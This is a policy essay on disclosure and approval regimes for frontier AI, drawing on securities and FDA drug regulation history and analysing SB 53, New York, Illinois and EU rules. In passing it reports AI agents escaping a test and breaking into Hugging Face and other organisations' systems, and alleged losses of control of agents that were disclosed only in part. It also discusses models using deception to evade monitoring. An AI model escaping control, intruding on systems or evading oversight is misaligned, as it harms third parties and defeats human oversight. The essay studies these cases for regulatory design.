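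But Hilke's study covers only offerings that companies tried to sell in several states, because shares offered in only one state and refused there had no market price to follow. His data therefore leave out local frauds, which merit review may have been best at stopping.

Studies in Wisconsin and Texas tried to follow the refused companies. Braisted reports that in both states the refused shares did better than the approved ones in the first year but had fallen behind by the third. The officials may have spotted weak companies, or the companies may have weakened because the officials denied them money. A regulator that blocks a frontier model will have similar difficulty proving it was right, since nobody will see what the model would have done if released.

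The best-known refusal came in December 1980, when Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple Computer's first public offering. A *Wall Street Journal* report from the time, quoted in R Street's *If we had it to do over again*, said the offering fell short of rules meant to weed out fashionable companies without solid earnings. Apple registered the offering in 27 states and didn't try to register it in six others with strict regulators. R Street lists Texas among those six, but Braisted says Texas approved the shares.

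In 2010, Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, used the case to warn against giving federal officials power to reject risky financial products (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *When is a new financial product "too risky"?*, 2010). But one famous mistake doesn't show that the rule was bad, since it might still have served investors well if it also kept out a hundred failures. A Massachusetts official's comment to the *Journal* is more revealing. The official regretted having let in Genentech, a biotechnology company whose share price had swung wildly after its own offering that year. Genentech went on to develop important cancer drugs. Officials see the approvals that embarrass them, but they may never learn what investors lost when an offering was refused.

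Mahoney and Mei tried to measure that cost by comparing the growth of manufacturing capital (factories, stocks of goods and money owed by customers) in states that adopted these laws between 1911 and 1918 with its growth in states that did not. Capital grew more slowly after a state adopted a law, and more businesses failed. They think officials turned away enough sound companies to outweigh the benefit of stopping frauds. The evidence is only suggestive. The census reported capital only every five years, and the states without these laws had already been growing faster before 1911, which Mahoney and Mei had to correct for statistically. They found no significant effect in the five states that adopted laws after 1913.

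Mahoney and Mei also cite a 2013 study by Agrawal, however, which found that publicly traded companies issued more shares, grew faster and paid more dividends under these laws. The two findings are compatible if established companies gained from investors' greater trust while young ones couldn't get permission. A licence for frontier models could likewise help some developers and shut out others, and a study of only the licensed developers would miss the harm to those shut out.

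In 1996 Congress largely ended the states' power to review nationally traded offerings.

### China's change from approval to registration

For about two decades, Chinese officials enforced disclosure rules much like those of other countries and also judged the merits of each company that wanted to go public (Zhao and Chen, 2023). Registration then replaced approval in stages. It began in 2019 on STAR, the Shanghai exchange's new board for technology companies, reached Shenzhen's ChiNext board in 2020, and covered the main boards by 2023.

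Most of the early studies look at prices. *The Impacts of Registration Regime Implementation on IPO Pricing Efficiency* (2023) concludes that new shares were priced more efficiently under registration than under approval, and most efficiently on STAR. According to *The Short-Term Impacts of the Registration-Based IPO Reform in China*, the reform reduced underpricing, the sale of new shares for less than the market will pay soon afterwards. It also raised the cost of going public, even though it removed the approval gate.

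These results don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the 2020 reform of ChiNext also removed limits on how far a share's price could move on its first day of trading, which could have changed prices on its own. Companies under registration had to produce documents that met the rules, but according to *The Impact of Regulation Regime Changes on ChiNext IPOs* (2022), such documents need not be informative, and the true quality of the information was probably lower than under approval. The paper infers this rather than measuring it, but the inference is plausible, because an official who has to decide whether a company is good enough has more reason to keep asking questions than one who checks whether the filing is complete.

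China also partly reversed course. In August 2023, when investors were losing confidence, the authorities tightened their standards for new offerings on ChiNext and STAR. Shi (2025), an undergraduate thesis, found that shares listed afterwards rose significantly more at first, and interpreted this as a sign of better companies. But the pricing studies call a large initial rise underpricing and treat it as a defect. Initial price rises have therefore been counted both for and against the gate, and under either interpretation they are weak evidence of how sound the companies were.

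Registration came with much heavier penalties. Acuity Knowledge Partners, a research firm, says that the maximum fine for a fraudulent offering rose from 5% of the money raised to 100%, and the maximum for breaking the disclosure rules rose from 600,000 yuan to 10 million. Chinese lawmakers evidently thought that a system without official approval needed stronger deterrence. Pricing studies can't show whether the heavier penalties worked, because they can't distinguish an undiscovered fraud from a good company.

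### Boilerplate and overload

A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still reveal very little. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 56% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue listed AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2024. Many used stock phrases that would fit any company, and SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies to ask for more detail about AI. Strauss and colleagues also collected 7,856 current reports that mentioned AI between November 2022 and September 2025 and found that nearly all covered business deals and financial results rather than risks.

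Vague warnings appeal to companies because they offer some protection from lawsuits and reveal nothing to competitors. An AI developer could similarly write that its model "may be misused" without saying what its testers got it to do.

Rules that require a particular fact leave less room for this. Before 1934, more than a third of New York-listed companies kept their sales secret, and the new forms required the figure. Format matters too. Sommer described a sample of 70 companies that had broken down their earnings by type of business for the SEC. Only 45 also gave a breakdown in their reports to shareholders, where it was optional, and only 33 gave similar figures in both places. Readers who want to compare companies, or models, need everyone to report the same information in the same way.

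More detail can overwhelm readers. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people already face far more of it than they can read or understand. Each new form may look inexpensive and useful, but it leaves people less attention for the others. William O. Douglas, who later chaired the SEC, had written in 1933 that people who needed investment advice would get little comfort from balance sheets, because they lacked the training to use them or cared only about quick profits. Sommer conceded forty years later that most individual investors rarely looked at the filings.

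Share markets partly solve the problem of unread disclosures, because most investors don't need to read them. If analysts and large funds read a filing and sell, the price falls for everyone, including buyers who have never heard of it. The law professor Homer Kripke therefore criticised the SEC for writing its rules for ordinary people instead of professionals. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection to mandated disclosure is strongest for documents such as loan agreements and medical consent forms, where each person has to understand the text on their own.

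### Who can act on a report about a model

If a report reveals that a company's debts are larger than expected, its share price falls, which compensates new buyers for the risk. A frontier model has no price that signals its dangers to everyone, and the outsiders it could harm get nothing when a report reveals the danger. Cutting the model's price would make matters worse, because more people could afford to use it.

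The materiality test has the same gap because it depends on what matters to investors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders, and that the developer could never pay more than $2 billion in damages. The expected harm to outsiders is $1 billion, but the expected cost to shareholders is only $20 million, which few investors would notice in a company worth hundreds of billions. Lost customers might add to that cost, and the risk from a more alarming model would be material, but disclosures under securities law will tend to understate dangers to other people. Those people also can't sue under that law, because it compensates investors for losses on shares.

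Strauss and colleagues regard the focus on business effects as a strength, and they prefer reports on material impacts to reports on "abstract" capabilities. They want the SEC to extend its existing rules to AI because companies, courts and investors already understand them. This approach would suit failures that have already cost a company money, but it would work badly for a capability that no one has yet misused, which is what a government most needs to hear about early. Periodic reporting requirements also don't cover developers that remain private. Congress made it easier to stay private in 2012, when it raised the main threshold for compulsory registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000. Strauss and colleagues single out two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and only Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

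The usual reply is that AI disclosures should have different readers, most obviously regulators. They can employ specialists, compare reports from several developers and demand more information, so they can handle long or technical reports. But a regulator can respond to a dangerous model only if the law gives it some power over the release, whereas an investor who dislikes a filing can refuse to buy.

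Insurers are the closest substitute for a share price. An insurer that learned of a dangerous capability could raise the developer's premium or refuse to cover the release, which would put pressure on the developer even if its customers didn't care. This works only if developers are liable for the harm and need insurance against it. Even then, an insurer has little reason to worry about losses above its policy limit, and the largest disasters would exceed that limit.

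Companies that run power grids, hospitals and widely used software have the most reason to read reports on a model's cyber capabilities, because they are the likely victims and can defend themselves. To repair flaws before attackers have a model able to find them, these companies need to know, some weeks before release, which kinds of system are at risk. Attackers could use the same details, so the reports would have to be confidential. If a report were about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, laboratories that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully and health agencies could prepare, but most potential victims could not use the report to protect themselves.

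## Writing a disclosure duty for frontier models

A disclosure duty has to specify who must report what, to whom, how fast, and what happens if they don't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers all of this in a few pages, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow the same pattern. The EU's rules require more, but most of the reports stay confidential.

### Who has to report

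The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and the heaviest duties apply only to this group.

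Both numbers are convenient for a statute because a company can usually work them out before it knows what its model can do, but neither measures danger. The revenue test exempts a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing, even if its model matches the best on the market. A test based on spending on computing power would cover that laboratory.

The computation threshold will also go out of date, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The legislature conceded in the act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

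New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The EU's is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### What they have to report

SB 53 sends some information to the public and some only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information | Deadline |
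|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Risk assessments of a new model | Large developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
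| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

The safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights and the developer's response to incidents. SB 53 sets no thresholds and names no tests, but it requires the developer to follow the framework it has published. A company that promises to test whether its models can help build a biological weapon therefore has a legal duty to run that test. A duty to disclose only known risks discourages testing. Requiring developers to follow their frameworks partly solves this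 problem, but they still decide how strong a test to promise.

Developers can include the report on a new model in its system card, the document they already publish to describe a model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, give the results and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A developer need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it has nothing to summarise if it has made no assessment. Making no assessments at all would probably break the law, since the company's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, though the act sets no minimum.

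The definition of catastrophic risk has wider gaps. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
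- escape the control of its developer or user

A model that helps a human attacker shut down a hospital network does none of these. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not count either, because no single incident is large enough. A company could therefore stop reporting how much its model helps human hackers and still comply, if it first amended its framework and published a justification. This omission is serious because the White House ordered its review of frontier models partly because of their hacking skills.

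### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is loss of control of a model, if this kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

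Only the last of these covers a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt.

The gap mattered within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI made it public anyway and then asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That worry is fair for costly testing rules but less so for incident reports, which cost little if a company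 has few incidents.

The simplest fix would be to count theft of weights and loss of control whether or not anyone gets hurt. The act's whistleblower chapter does this in part, because it counts a theft of weights that damages property.

That chapter protects employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

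### Deadlines and penalties

Both of SB 53's deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time. Late discovery is a realistic concern, since KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. A legislature could instead run the deadlines from the day a developer should reasonably have noticed the incident, or set minimum standards for monitoring.

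The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act doesn't specify whether a report that arrives a month late counts as one violation or one for each day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than a hundred-thousandth of that. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

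In California, a developer is not liable for a false statement about catastrophic risk if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A company that sells shares has no such defence for false statements in its registration statement. The California rule is more lenient toward honest mistakes, which are likely in a field with immature tests, but it also gives developers less reason to check their claims.

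### How New York and Illinois differ

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then amended it to match California's law more closely. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. The most important is how quickly developers must report incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the deal in December 2025, she said developers would have 72 hours. They would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also creates an oversight office, so specialists will read the reports.

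Illinois added outside audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which requires leading developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, but they don't have to judge whether the framework is any good.

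New York and California also considered audits. New York dropped its version after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California removed audits from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois's audits won't produce evidence soon. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that the state's whistleblower rules and required reports to the state begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

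### The European version

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

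The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act. They send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a report on its risks and safeguards, but the public sees at most a summary of either document.

The code also sets different deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt, so the code avoids the largest gap in California's definition.

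Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a developer with €20 billion of sales, the maximum fine is €600 million. In the invented example where testing and publishing cost a developer $15 million on average, a fine of this size would make skipping the test more expensive on average than complying, even if the authorities caught only one offender in 30.

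The first real use of these powers may come soon. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October after agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

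The act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, while lawyers quoted in October doubted that the act extended that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, so the confidential reports it already held probably didn't include that information.

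### What the duties have produced

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the questions and the companies had partly changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. SB 53 took effect a few weeks later, so these scores provide a baseline but don't measure the law's effect.

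Later editions of the index may not show it either. The index gives many of its points for information about training data, computing resources and how people use a model. SB 53 requires almost none of this, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. The index also measures how much a company publishes, so a thorough account of weak tests can earn a good score.

In February 2026, in the first prominent accusation of a breach, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently for long periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but it had clarified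 this point in the safety report that accompanied the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an inquiry.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows both the value and the limit of making a developer follow its own rules. Because the company's promise and its report were both public, outsiders could compare them and find an apparent mismatch. But the company had written the rule itself, and it explained the ambiguous part in the same report that announced the model. A better law would apply such clarifications only to later models, or at least require the developer to publish them before it decides on a release.

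California has achieved more by investigating than by waiting for reports. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

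The investigators apparently learned little beyond the number. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but it also asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them. SB 53 offers neither remedy for a missing or misleading report.

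The incident reports that developers file under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor that combines the incidents and omits the developers' names. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers and insurers can't use it to find out which developers had them.

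*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), is the fullest assessment so far. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. But it concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. It adds that the state will need a way to prioritize incident reports. A broader definition would soon make that necessary, given the 80 losses of control at one company.

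### What Anthropic told its investors

A striking disclosure of the autumn came through securities law. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet the threshold is to "observe or expect" capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the increase. A company that meets it may soon have models whose capabilities outpace its safety work.

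Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what Anthropic wrote about this in its safety documents and in the filings for its share offering:

- **August:** Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.
- **26 October:** the original filing warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** the first amendment added that this had already occurred in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
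- **9 November:** the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.
- **10 November:** the second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

The last two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model and the filing describes the company's overall progress. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company also admitted in the filings that it had failed to spot an earlier acceleration in time, which would matter to any regulator.

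Securities law had two advantages here. Liability for omissions made it risky to leave the registration statement out of date, and the statement covered the whole business. SB 53's public reports describe individual models at release, so they are poorly suited to disclosing a trend across several models, some of them unreleased. Anthropic may have covered the trend in its confidential summaries on internal use, but the public would not know. A disclosure duty could fill this gap by requiring a regular report on the whole company, with a prompt update whenever the company concludes that it has met one of its own thresholds.

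Relying on securities law alone would be a mistake, however. A private competitor in the same position could have stayed silent, and this danger was unusually clearly tied to profit, because faster research could lead to better products.

Even this disclosure left out the evidence. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The original filing devoted 90 pages to risk, including a statement that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the filing nevertheless played down the danger. The most useful new information was in a few altered sentences, which readers could find only by comparing versions. SB 53 makes developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, and it could require the same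 when they change their conclusions.

Anthropic also had a threshold to report on only because it had defined one in its own safety framework. Securities law then gave it a strong reason to tell the public that the threshold had been reached.

### Self-written standards, redaction and hazardous detail

The most common complaint about SB 53 is that developers write the standards they have to meet. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The worry is that companies have reason to promise less if they can be fined for breaking their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from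 earlier commitments, though it hasn't shown that legal liability is the cause.

The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, replies that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a legislature that fixed them now would be guessing. This is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but a law can still require developers to name the capabilities they tested for, describe how hard the testers tried, and explain what result would have stopped the release. Readers could then see which companies had promised less than others.

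Redaction is harder to police. SB 53 lets developers remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But the act doesn't require them to show the full text to anyone, so the attorney general would have to demand it in an investigation. OpenAI's alleged response to the subpoenas suggests that getting it could be slow.

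There are good reasons for some redactions. Anthropic withheld forecasts of its future models' performance from the public because, it said, they could help other developers move faster. If that is true, publishing them would have increased the danger the report was about. Similarly, anyone with access to a model could follow a published account of how testers got it to design a pathogen, and a thief could learn from the result alone which weights to steal.

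These reasons all apply less strongly to a regulator that can keep secrets. The developer could automatically send the regulator the full report and publish a version without the hazardous parts. The regulator could then order the developer to restore anything it had cut without good reason. Under the EU's code, developers already send detailed reports to the AI Office, but the public gets too little to check them against. In California, developers publish more, but state officials may see no more than the public does. If a law combined the two approaches, the regulator would need enough specialists to read the reports and secure storage for them, because a collection of reports on how to make frontier models misbehave would be a target for theft.

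## What drug regulation shows about approval gates

SB 53 lets a developer release a model after weak tests, but a drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new medicine. Congress took more than half a century to adopt that requirement. It first required honest labelling and then a waiting period, two weaker rules that resemble what lawmakers have tried so far with frontier models.

### From honest labels to approval

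The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false labels, but companies didn't have to tell the government anything before they sold a drug. A 1912 amendment extended the ban to false claims about cures, but prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, describes the case of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman sold as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman. The congressman Waxman (2003), in *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences*, explains that honest belief in the product was a complete defence. A seller therefore had no reason to find out whether his product worked. SB 53's good-faith defence is narrower, because the developer's statement must also be reasonable.

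In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a sulfa drug, an early treatment for infections, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 107 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A manufacturer could go ahead unless the FDA objected within 60 days, or within up to 180 if it postponed the decision.

That rule narrowly kept thalidomide, a German sedative, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the evidence was too weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to thousands of malformed babies. Meanwhile, the American company had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as an experimental drug, which the 1938 act allowed with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics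 of Policy Analysis*, about 20,000 patients received them, and women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. A release gate for AI would have the same loophole if a developer could share an unapproved model with thousands of people by calling them testers.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also gave the FDA more control over trials. It removed the time limit on the agency's approval decisions as well, according to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2007).

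| Law | What a company had to do before selling a new drug | What happened if the FDA did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Label it honestly | The company could sell it |
| 1938 | Submit evidence of safety and wait | The company could sell it when the time ran out |
| 1962 | Submit evidence of safety and effectiveness, and wait for approval | The drug stayed off the market |

Critics have long pointed out that the 1962 law doesn't fit the thalidomide disaster that led to it. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have passed the new tests. They may well be right, since thalidomide did work as a sedative, and a trial of how well people sleep would not detect harm to unborn children. The longer trials might still have helped by accident, because reports of birth defects in Europe would have had more time to arrive.

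### How the FDA judges an application

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then needs permission to begin human trials. It runs small trials to look for toxic effects and a suitable dose, then larger ones to compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. The application for approval contains the results of all this work, records on individual patients, details of how the company makes the drug, and the proposed label.

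Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted an application of 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Applications were already growing quickly under the weaker rule that preceded the 1962 law, so that law can't account for the whole increase.

FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists read the application. They can rerun the company's analyses from the patient records instead of trusting its summary, and inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. The agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it doesn't have to follow. It then approves the drug for particular uses or asks for more evidence. It aims to decide within ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, but if it misses the target, the company still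 can't sell the drug without approval.

No drug is perfectly safe, so the officials weigh its risks against its benefits. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. (The agency did later approve it, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer.)

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing better than a placebo in one trial. Its chance of doing so in two out of two is about one in 1,600. But if the company can run ten trials and submit the best two, the chance rises to about one in 40. The standard therefore depends on the FDA also knowing about the failed trials. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the agency sees trials and their results on roughly the same schedule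 as the company, though in less detail.

The company and FDA staff also agree beforehand on end points, the outcomes that will count as success, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). This resembles the arrangement that did well in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where the evaluator announces a standard before the firm begins its research.

The standard has loosened. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024, and found that the number of studies supporting each approval fell steadily. The count doesn't measure whether the remaining studies were better, but it shows that an approval gate can demand less evidence over time while its basic structure stays the same.

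### Evidence that companies would not otherwise have collected

Congress held long hearings on the drug industry before 1962. According to Waxman's summary of the testimony, companies rarely tested properly whether a drug worked when the law didn't require proof. Doctors relied on advertisements and salesmen, because the evidence was unpublished, scattered across hundreds of journals, or missing. Individual doctors couldn't tell from experience whether a drug worked, since many patients get better anyway.

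The 1962 law changed that. Carpenter explains that the FDA usually sets a higher standard for launching a drug than the company would set for itself, so the company runs more experiments. The company also has to return to the FDA with its next drug, and new drugs earn more than old ones, so the agency's trust is valuable. Seidman notes that in the 1970s manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs in Latin America than in the United States, and disclosed less about the hazards, because American promotional material had to meet FDA standards.

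The Drug Efficacy Study is the best measure of what the waiting-period rule had let through. The 1962 law applied to old drugs as well as new ones, so in 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had approved only for safety since 1938. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) describes how 180 specialists, in 30 panels, examined evidence from manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim for each drug separately, making tens of thousands of decisions.

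The reviewers found adequate evidence for fewer than one claim in five. Waxman reports that the FDA's completed formal review found that 1,099 of 3,443 drugs could not be shown to work for any use. Some were among the 200 best-selling drugs in the country.

A drug could fail this review and still work, since many old products had never had a proper trial. The weaker 1938 law had required evidence only of safety, and companies supplied nothing more. Officials checked each new drug before sale for a quarter of a century, yet at the end neither they nor the country's doctors knew which ones worked. A gate for frontier models that covered biological weapons but not cyberattacks would probably leave the same kind of gap in the evidence.

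Removing the old drugs took far longer than approving them had. A company could demand a hearing, and its drug could stay on sale while the case was open. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the most recent final decision came in May 2026, in a 1976 case about hormone tablets. A few cases are still open. Legislators who plan to start with disclosure and add an approval gate later should expect similar trouble with models already on the market.

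### Drugs that arrived late or never

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law harmed patients more than it helped them. He used the growth of the drug market to predict how many drugs with new active ingredients would have appeared without the law. His prediction was 41 a year, compared with the 16 a year that appeared (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. To test whether they were, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs just after launch with demand four years later. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned how well the drugs worked. It barely changed, so he concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated an annual gain of about $100 million from less spending on ineffective drugs, against annual losses of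 $300 million to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information and another $50 million from weaker competition. Mulligan restates the net loss as the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

Other economists disputed the cause of the decline. Law, an economic historian, notes that Peter Temin dated much of it to before 1962, though later work by Steven Wiggins supported the view that the approval process reduced the supply of new medicines. Peltzman had tried to allow for the earlier decline. He also found that American introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones, so a worldwide shortage of good ideas is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

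The FDA replied that the number of *important* new drugs had stayed roughly level for 22 years. If so, the law had mostly stopped minor variations on existing products. Peltzman objected that the FDA's ratings of importance were subjective and said that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant shift.

His estimate of the benefits is weaker than his count of the drugs. It assumes that doctors soon discover which drugs don't work, yet the Drug Efficacy Study found best-sellers with no good evidence behind them, so steady sales are poor proof that a medicine works. Doctors did learn something, though, since Mulligan notes that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective lost market share after launch. Most such calculations also omit a benefit that Katz (2007) describes in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*. Approval certifies quality, which lets doctors trust a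 new drug from an unfamiliar company, and that trust may encourage innovation.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared individual drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost from side effects. The gap in access was especially wide for heart and circulatory drugs. An article in the Cato Institute's archive reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. Part of the cause was a single official. FDA staff told Seidman that this official had been able to block heart drugs, and that he distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already.

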